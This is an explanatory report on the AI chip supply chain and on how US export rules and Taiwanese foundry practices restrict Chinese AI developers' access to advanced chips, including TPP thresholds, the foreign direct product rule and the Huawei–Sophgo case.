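# How US and Taiwanese control of advanced chipmaking constrains Chinese AI companies

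## What an AI chip is made of and who controls each step

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models depend on specialized processors. American firms design most of the advanced ones, and one Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines, materials and memory from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Since October 2022, the US government, with help from some of the other countries, has used that concentration to restrict what Chinese AI companies can buy, rent or have made for them. China has chip designers, factories and toolmakers, but at the most advanced steps they trail the foreign leaders, often by years.

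### What the chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An AI chip, or accelerator, does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The most common type of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the American company Nvidia first sold for video games.

Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them. In training, the software makes predictions about text or other data, measures its errors, adjusts the model's numbers slightly and repeats. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and every answer requires further calculation.

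A company's computing power, or "compute", depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how much of the time they do useful work. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ per second but achieves only 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips would take about 290 days, and a hundred thousand would take about 29 if they worked together equally well. Chips half as fast would take twice as long. A company that is short of chips therefore has to train a smaller model, wait longer, or take chips away from its researchers and customers.

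AI chips differ in speed, so analysts usually count them in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its best guess is that three leading American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had fewer than 4 million. New supply comes overwhelmingly from American designers. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google shipped 976,000, and China's Huawei shipped 132,000.

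### From design to data center

An Nvidia chip begins as code that describes what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that code into a layout of transistors and wires, then checks that the layout will work and that a factory can make it, a job too large to do by hand. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports that a modern flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, and that a design for one recent generation of technology has to satisfy more than 25,000 manufacturing rules. Three suppliers hold over 85% of the EDA market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to a German group but grew out of an American firm.

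Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. For example, the Grace processor that Nvidia pairs with its GPUs uses designs from Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts Arm's share of the market for such core designs at 43% and American firms' share at 52%, based on data from about 2021.

Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factories. Companies that manufacture other firms' designs are called foundries, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names two, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives TSMC 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC's share at 72.5% a quarter earlier. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry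 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026, but of a broader market that includes companies manufacturing chips they designed themselves.

The foundry works on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. Its machines build the circuits layer by layer over the whole disc, and a saw then cuts the disc into dies, each of which is one chip. Some dies are defective, and the share that work is called the yield. A foundry with half the yield needs twice as many wafers to deliver the same number of working chips, so yield strongly affects cost.

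A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". The names once referred to a length on the chip, but they no longer correspond to any actual measurement. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and reduces the energy used per calculation. TSMC introduced its 7 nm process in 2018 and is now increasing production at 2 nm. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a 4 nm process.

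National totals don't show these differences between nodes. *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (Evertiq, 2025), citing industry and think-tank figures, puts China at 24% of the world's wafer fabrication and Taiwan at 18%. But *Semiconductors*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes China as a major producer of chips on older technology that lags in advanced chips. Factories using the older technology supply cars and appliances, and are little help to a company training a large AI model.

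Each layer of a chip goes through a similar cycle in the factory. One machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, a lithography machine prints the pattern with light, and others etch away the unwanted material and clean the wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the largest supplier of chipmaking equipment, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. It is also the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. The next four largest equipment suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States and Tokyo Electron from Japan.

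Some narrower markets are even more concentrated. In Lin's data, two American firms made all of the electrochemical coating tools, and two Japanese firms made 96% of the machines that apply and develop photoresist. These shares have probably fallen somewhat since. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* found that Chinese toolmakers gained ground in etching, deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint.

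Japan's position is strongest in materials. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* reports that three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, hold about 90% of the market for EUV photoresist. China has no EUV machines in production to use it in, but TrendForce, citing Taiwanese press, describes the country as almost entirely reliant on Japanese suppliers for the resists used in older processes, from 65 nm down to 7 nm.

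A finished GPU die is of little use alone because it processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Nvidia therefore buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three companies in its HBM ranking: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix, according to an estimate for the third quarter of 2026 by the investment bank Bernstein, which Kwon (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24. South Korea's combined share would still be about the same.

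Packaging joins the processor and the memory. Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS technology, which places the GPU dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. Packaging capacity can limit output as much as die production can. Nvidia's rivals depend on this step too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data tracks how Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all draw on the same pools of advanced manufacturing, HBM and CoWoS capacity.

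Finally, contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards and build them into servers. In its report, Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which manufactures mainly in Thailand. The servers then go to a data center, where fast networks link thousands of GPUs so they can work on one model.

The table compares the leaders' shares with those of Chinese firms. The figures come from different years and use different definitions, so they are better for comparisons within a row than between rows.

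| Step | Leaders | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA: over 85% (Kundojjala and colleagues) | 3% of design software and licensed circuits (Evertiq) |
| AI chips, by computing power shipped | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon: about 97% of the companies counted (Voronoi) | Huawei: about 3% |
| Foundry | TSMC: 75% (Counterpoint Research) | SMIC: 5% |
| Factory machines | US 47%, Japan 26%, EU 18% (Evertiq) | Gaining share, except in lithography (Emerging Technology Observatory) |
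| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (Counterpoint Research) | No company in the ranking |
| Assembly, testing and packaging of all chips | Taiwan 28% (Evertiq) | 30%, the largest share |

### Why so few companies can do it

Cost is one barrier to producing advanced chips. An EUV machine sold for around $150 million when Lin wrote. Kundojjala and colleagues put the cost of a set of masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, at $40 million for an advanced design. An error that forces the designer to restart manufacturing costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by six months to a year. Only a company that expects to sell a great many chips can afford these costs.

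Advanced chipmaking takes more than money, though. Samsung has EUV machines and decades of experience, yet its foundry share has slipped, and Counterpoint Research identifies the yield of its 2 nm process as the key to winning advanced orders. Engineers raise yield by running wafers, finding the defects and correcting hundreds of steps, so the foundry with the most orders gets the most practice, and its suppliers learn alongside it. Foundries and design-software companies start preparing the files that describe a new process two years before production, and the foundries then tell their customers which checking tools to use. A newcomer to design software therefore has to win over the foundry as well as the chip designer.

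The markets for the most specialized inputs are tiny. Most EUV machines go to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and ASML, which makes the machines, buys their mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. So few buyers leave little room for a second supplier, and a chipmaker has good reason not to risk an expensive production line on an untested one. China's government can fund a second supplier anyway, but funding cannot so easily replace years of joint work with a leading customer.

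### Market share and the power to deny

Governments, not dominant suppliers, decide which products to keep out of China. Nvidia wants to sell there, but its annual report says that by early 2026 it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market and that it expects lasting harm if this continues. A government's legal reach does not depend on its country's market share. The United States has only about 10% of the world's wafer fabrication, but since 2020 it has applied its export law to some chips made abroad, on the ground that the factories use American technology, software or equipment.

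"US and Taiwanese control" is therefore shorthand. ASML needs export licenses from the Dutch government, Japan regulates its own toolmakers, and the two largest HBM producers are South Korean. Washington can press these governments, or try to regulate their companies through the American parts and software they use, but it cannot give them orders. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their rules on chipmaking machines closer to its own, and that differences remain.

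China has also used export controls, restricting sales abroad of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, all of which foreign manufacturers need. In July 2025 the United States dropped a new license requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

### The road to October 2022

China began trying to reduce its dependence before the US imposed its controls. In 2014 its government set the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry, in every part of the supply chain, by 2030. It then set up a state investment fund known as the Big Fund, which MERICS estimates has since invested more than 686 billion yuan (about 87.5 billion euros), in addition to local subsidies and private money. American companies could still sell China a wide range of chips, machines and software in those years. The Congressional Research Service notes that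 these sales earned them revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, showed how much damage a cutoff could do. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran in violation of US sanctions. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, so it halted its main operations within weeks. The ban ended that July, after President Trump intervened and ZTE agreed to pay a further $1 billion fine and replace its board.

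Huawei was a larger and more capable target. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a list of organizations that suppliers need a license to export to, which the government often refuses. According to MERICS, 33 of Huawei's 92 core suppliers were American. Huawei could still have its own chips made in Taiwan, so in May 2020 the department extended its rules to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. TSMC then stopped supplying the company. The department added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

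One weakness of controls on named companies was that business could move to companies not on the list. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand to a government-backed consortium in November 2020. The Commerce Department did not list Honor under its new owner, and Honor went back to buying from American suppliers. Nvidia could still sell its best AI chips to most Chinese customers until August 2022, when the US government told the company that it would need a license to export its A100 and H100 chips to China. In October, the Commerce Department issued rules for China as a whole, covering advanced chips and the machines used to make them.

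## How US export law reaches chips and factories abroad

The October 2022 rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act allows BIS to change the rules without consulting the public first, and many of the chip rules took effect before BIS considered comments on them. When companies complained about this after October 2022, BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

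### When a seller needs a license

The EAR apply to exports from the United States, to "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country. If a reseller in Malaysia ships an Nvidia server to Shanghai, US law applies to that shipment too.

Whether the seller needs a license depends partly on the item. BIS sorts sensitive products into numbered categories on its Commerce Control List, and the category determines which destinations require a license. Fast AI chips are in category 3A090, and computers containing them are in 4A090.

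License requirements also depend on the buyer, so a company on the Entity List may need a license for products that its Chinese competitors can buy without one. Listed companies can sometimes still buy these products. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, and notes that BIS's guidance for Huawei restricted 5G technology but not 4G.

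Finally, a seller may need a license because of what the buyer plans to do. An otherwise unrestricted machine needs a license if the seller knows it will go into a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so sellers can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking. BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt a seller to investigate. But a seller might not be liable if the buyer deceived it convincingly.

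BIS reviews license applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of approval", it normally grants the license, and under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses, though it can make exceptions. Under "case-by-case" review, it has no stated leaning. BIS can therefore loosen a control while keeping the license requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

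### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

US law reaches some foreign products through their American parts. Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. For China the limit is usually 25%, but for some sensitive products BIS sets it at zero. The rule works for a foreign server full of Nvidia GPUs but is much less useful for a bare chip from a Taiwanese factory, which may contain no American parts.

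The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how a company made the product. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers certain foreign products that come directly from specified American technology or software, and products of a factory whose essential equipment comes from such technology. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists ten versions of the rule, including ones for Russia and Iran.

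Suppose a British company designs an AI chip as fast as Nvidia's H100, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and wants to sell it to a cloud company in China. No American firm is involved in the sale, and the chip never enters the United States. The law applies like this:

1. The chip's speed puts it in category 3A090, which the version of the rule for advanced computing covers.
2. TSMC's factory uses American machines. One is enough if it is essential to production, and testing equipment counts. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR.
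3. The destination is China, so the British company needs a license from BIS.
4. BIS reviews the application, normally with a presumption of denial.

If the chip were much slower, the British company could sell it to most Chinese buyers without a license, but it would still need one to sell to Huawei. Huawei is among the companies marked on the Entity List with a footnote that applies a stricter version of the rule, covering products of any speed and even unfinished wafers. A foundry also needs a license to make a part that it knows will go into equipment Huawei has ordered. This stricter version stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020.

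Since a change in 2023, the rule can also cover a Chinese designer's files for a fast AI chip, because the designer probably created them with American software. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers saw the change as an attempt to stop Chinese designers from sending such files to foundries in Taiwan and elsewhere.

Foreign companies have strong reasons to comply. BIS can seek penalties against them or put them on the Entity List, which would restrict their supply of American machines, spare parts and software. A leading foundry would struggle to operate for long without these. But the rule would not cover a factory that used no American technology, which gives China another reason to develop its own machines. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended the rule to some foreign-made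 chipmaking machines.

### What Americans may not do

The EAR also restrict people. "US persons" include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when the goods are not subject to the EAR. For example, an American engineer working for a Chinese toolmaker generally can't service its machines at an advanced Chinese chip factory without a license. Since November 2023, BIS has exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

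BIS's 2023 rule covered activities including shipping, authorizing shipments and servicing. It excluded clerical work, published information and basic academic research, and BIS agreed that Americans could still teach Chinese students. BIS regulates the covered activities on the grounds that they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It acknowledged that a particular factory might have nothing to do with weapons, but said applicants could make that argument when seeking a license.

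One commenter pointed out that engineers could give up their American citizenship and keep working in China. BIS answered that it strongly discouraged this and had no authority over immigration. It warned that anyone who did so shouldn't assume they could return to the United States.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main legal measure of an AI chip's speed is its total processing performance (TPP):

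TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works with. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step as separate operations. Manufacturers usually count them this way too, so TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length.

Many chips run faster on shorter numbers, which are less precise. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Both speeds give a TPP of about 15,800, so a manufacturer can't lower the chip's TPP by choosing the other format. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

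BIS also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimeters. Dies made with older, flat transistors don't count toward the area. Meeting any row of this table puts a data-center chip in category 3A090:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (most powerful) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
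| 3A090.b (less powerful) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Only the 4,800 limit applies to chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming GPUs. Sellers can supply some chips without an individual license if they notify BIS in advance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) created a separate exception for sales that need no notice.

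The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H100 is over both limits for the top category. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, uses a die of the same size but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16) is just below the 2,400 limit in the third row, and its density of about 2.9 is just below the 3.2 limit in the fourth, so it isn't in either category.

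The H20 passed these tests, but the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a license to sell the chip anyway. BIS can impose a license requirement on a named company by writing to it, without first changing the general rule. The H20 was a plausible target because it had fast memory, which is valuable for inference but isn't captured by TPP, which measures only calculation.

### Why BIS rewrote the 2022 test

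The original test also used a processing limit of 4,800, but it covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Large training runs split work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections make training less efficient.

Nvidia responded by reducing the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, in China. It did not reduce their AI processing speed, so the H800 still had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used H800s for a language model. BIS concluded that chips outside its rule could provide "nearly comparable" training capability, and in October 2023 it dropped the connection test, so that a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under the rule.

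A limit on speed alone would have created another loophole. A designer could divide an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950, and a Chinese company could buy four times as many. But each small chip would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the limit of 5.92. To get below the density limit, a designer has to make the chip slower or spread the same processing power over much more silicon, which costs more.

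### The sequence of rules

BIS has changed the controls repeatedly, often in response to a way around the previous version. These are the main steps:

| Date | What BIS changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines for China, along with support from US persons. It added Macau in January 2023. | To limit China's military modernization and surveillance |
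| October 2023 | Adopted the current TPP and density tests. Extended licensing to more countries, and to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere. | Nvidia's modified chips, and purchases through foreign subsidiaries |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more machines, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List. | To make it harder for China to produce advanced chips |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, and separately required foundries to check their customers more carefully. | To close routes through third countries and intermediaries |
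| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. | Opposition from industry and US partners |
| September 2025 | Extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned and half-owned affiliates, then suspended the change in November. | To cover unnamed subsidiaries; the suspension was part of a trade truce |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case review of H200 sales to China. | To support US leadership in AI, according to BIS |
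| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese firms' use of overseas data centers, required licenses for five more countries, and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. | To stop companies from avoiding the limits on physical shipments |

Until January 2025, the rules mostly became stricter. Since then, the US government has tightened some and relaxed others, and sometimes used them in trade negotiations. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former officials object to trading national security decisions for commercial concessions.

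The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19. The five countries it covers are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finds a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt there if the exporter meets reporting requirements. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, so BIS does not always control the policies it has to enforce. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

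### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, days before President Biden left office. Earlier controls had focused on China and countries through which it might obtain chips. The new rule set up licensing for almost the whole world and divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners would have had largely free access. China, Russia, North Korea and others would have faced a presumption of denial. Most countries fell in between, and the rule would have limited the total computing power each company could install in each of them, although data centers could apply for advance approval.

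The rule also restricted exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It applied to models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose weights were not public.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months.

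In November 2023, the US began requiring a license to supply advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its own worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, some companies were unsure whether they could sell those chips without a license to, say, a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary.

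On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) attributed the uncertainty about whether it did to the way BIS had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

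BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept some of its provisions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies to every destination. A fast chip from TSMC can therefore be subject to US law even when it is shipped to a country for which the seller needs no license.

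### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The Entity List traditionally covered only the organizations it named. If Huawei was listed but one of its subsidiaries was not, a supplier could often sell to the subsidiary, provided the goods weren't ultimately for Huawei. A listed company could also set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS could add it to the list.

In September 2025, BIS adopted the "affiliates rule", also called the 50% rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies on the list. Their stakes are added together, so two listed firms with 25% each would be enough. The rule would not have covered Honor after Huawei sold it to a consortium that was not on the list. Suppliers also have to investigate who owns their customers, which can be hard when the owners are private companies.

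BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, during the US-China trade truce. It estimated that a one-year suspension would reduce license applications by only 245 (Federal Register, 2025). That figure may understate the rule's effect, because a supplier who expected a refusal might drop the customer without applying.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to January 10, 2027. China also announced a two-month extension of its suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked to the latest trade talks. As of early December, the affiliates rule is not in effect, but it will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

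### How much BIS can enforce

BIS is small for an agency with worldwide responsibilities. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, complained that its budget was about $200 million, which she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets. Those responsibilities have grown considerably since then.

Checking where licensed chips are and who is using them may be harder for BIS than processing applications. BIS expected the new H200 policy to bring only about 100 more applications a year, but one license can cover a large number of chips, and checking them requires inspectors on site. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China. It also reports that BIS has not published its annual report on trade with China since 2022, which makes its work harder to assess. A 2025 law now requires BIS to give Congress details of its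 licensing and inspections each year.

BIS therefore relies heavily on companies to police their customers. H200 exporters must have an independent American laboratory test samples from their shipments, and Chinese buyers must screen remote users. The November 2026 rule requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. These companies know their customers better than BIS does, but they lose money when they turn one away.

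Penalties can come years after a violation. Cadence, an American chip-design software company, sold tools to China's National University of Defense Technology from 2015 to 2021, even though BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million to settle the criminal and civil charges.

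## Taiwan's foundries and Taiwan's own export rules

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips can try to design its own, but it needs a foundry to make them. Few foundries offer the most advanced processes. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025 and scheduled another process, A16, for the second half of 2026. Samsung and Intel also make very advanced chips, but they make far fewer for outside customers.

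TSMC has about three quarters of the whole foundry market, and its lead in advanced chips is even larger. The common claim that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips goes back to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity below 10 nm in 2019. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American plants have expanded since then, so Taiwan's share is probably lower now, though still large.

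A Chinese chip designer that TSMC turns away can't send the same files to Samsung, because each foundry has its own manufacturing rules and engineers would have to redo much of the layout. Samsung and Intel also use American machines, which brings their chips under the same US law. That leaves Chinese designers with SMIC and smaller domestic foundries.

### The end of TSMC's work for Huawei

Huawei was once one of TSMC's largest customers, accounting for about 14% of its revenue in 2019, second only to Apple. In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

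The Entity List restrictions of May 2019 initially increased Huawei's reliance on TSMC. Industry sources told CSIS that American chipmakers were losing sales because Huawei was replacing their products with its own designs, which foreign foundries could still make. The foreign direct product rule of May 2020 was meant to stop this. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments to the company that September.

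The May rule covered only chips designed by Huawei or its subsidiary HiSilicon. Huawei therefore stockpiled other companies' chips until August, when the US government extended the rule to any chip made with American technology. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. In early 2023 the company hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, which let Huawei save its remaining chips for other products.

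TSMC suffered much less. Other customers took the capacity that Huawei had used, and its revenue grew in both 2020 and 2021.

### How Huawei obtained TSMC dies anyway

Huawei still needed a foundry for its Ascend AI chips. TechSpot, citing Reuters and its unnamed sources, reported that Huawei gave a design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that could still order from TSMC, and that Sophgo passed it to TSMC as its own. TSMC made the dies on a 7 nm-class process. Sophgo has denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

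In the fall of 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, exposing the arrangement (Claims Journal, 2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. That November, the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI.

The researcher Lennart Heim estimates that TSMC made almost 3 million dies matching the design, most of which probably reached Huawei. Huawei's later 910C uses two dies, so 3 million dies could make at most 1.5 million processors, before any packaging losses. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* gives a lower figure of around a million.

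It is less clear how long the stock lasted. TechInsights found TSMC dies in 910C samples in October 2025, about a year after the shipments stopped, so Huawei's supply lasted many months past the cutoff. But a teardown can't show how many dies were left in storage.

The US Commerce Department investigated TSMC over the case, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, wrote that it was unclear how or when the matter would end, and no settlement appears to have followed. A penalty of that size would be rare. Claims Journal compares it with the $300 million that Seagate, an American disk drive maker, agreed to pay in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei.

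### What a foundry must now check

The Sophgo case exposed a weakness in the controls. The legal limits depend on a chip's speed, but a foundry may have to rely on the customer to report it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts can prevent a foundry from analyzing a customer's design, and that speed is hard to judge from the design file. The customer can also have another company package several dies into one fast processor.

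BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the speed limits, so in January 2025 it shifted the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, even a phone processor, BIS presumes that it is a data-center AI chip in the most restricted category.

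Under the 2025 rule, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **The designer is trusted.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. It also temporarily accepted other "authorized" designers from Taiwan and partner countries if they had no Chinese parent and agreed to let the foundry report on them.
- **The foundry packages the chip.** It must do so outside China and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
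- **An approved packaging company does the work.** BIS named 24 such companies, which could confirm the transistor count in the same way.

The limit for products without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the dies in the package. Suppose a process fits 90 million per square millimeter. A 300-square-millimeter die then counts as 27 billion, which is under the limit, but a package with two of them counts as 54 billion. Leaving part of a die empty doesn't lower the count, because the calculation uses the density the process allows.

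This test is cruder than measuring speed but much harder to cheat, because the foundry knows which process it used and how large the die is, and whoever packages the chip knows how many dies went in.

Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on authorized designers, including what they bought and how much. A vetting form covers warning signs, such as a customer that overpays or gives a freight company as the final destination. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end of the initial authorization period from April to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying.

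### The route that closed in November 2026

A Chinese designer could never join the approved list, because BIS excludes companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. But until November 2026 the designer could still have a chip made at TSMC if the foundry or an approved packager confirmed that the transistor count was low enough.

The November rule removed that option for designers in China, other restricted countries, and the five countries newly subject to licensing, which include Singapore. It also covers designers whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. Lee (2026) writes in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* that the rule targets Chinese-funded shell companies that split an AI processor into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from Taiwanese or Korean foundries. An independent Singaporean designer can still ask BIS for approval, but a Chinese-owned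 one needs a license for each advanced chip unless an exception applies.

*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says TSMC reacted at once by ordering a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US license. Affected customers can generally still use TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States or Europe.

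Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until November 19. Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements, so it is hard to say how much computing power China has lost. The restrictions also affect products that have little to do with AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among those at risk. South Korea's Samsung reportedly suspended some shipments too.

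### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has its own export law but was slow to use it against Huawei. Its International Trade Administration added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers only in June 2025, five years after TSMC stopped serving Huawei under US rules. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to sell controlled strategic goods to either one.

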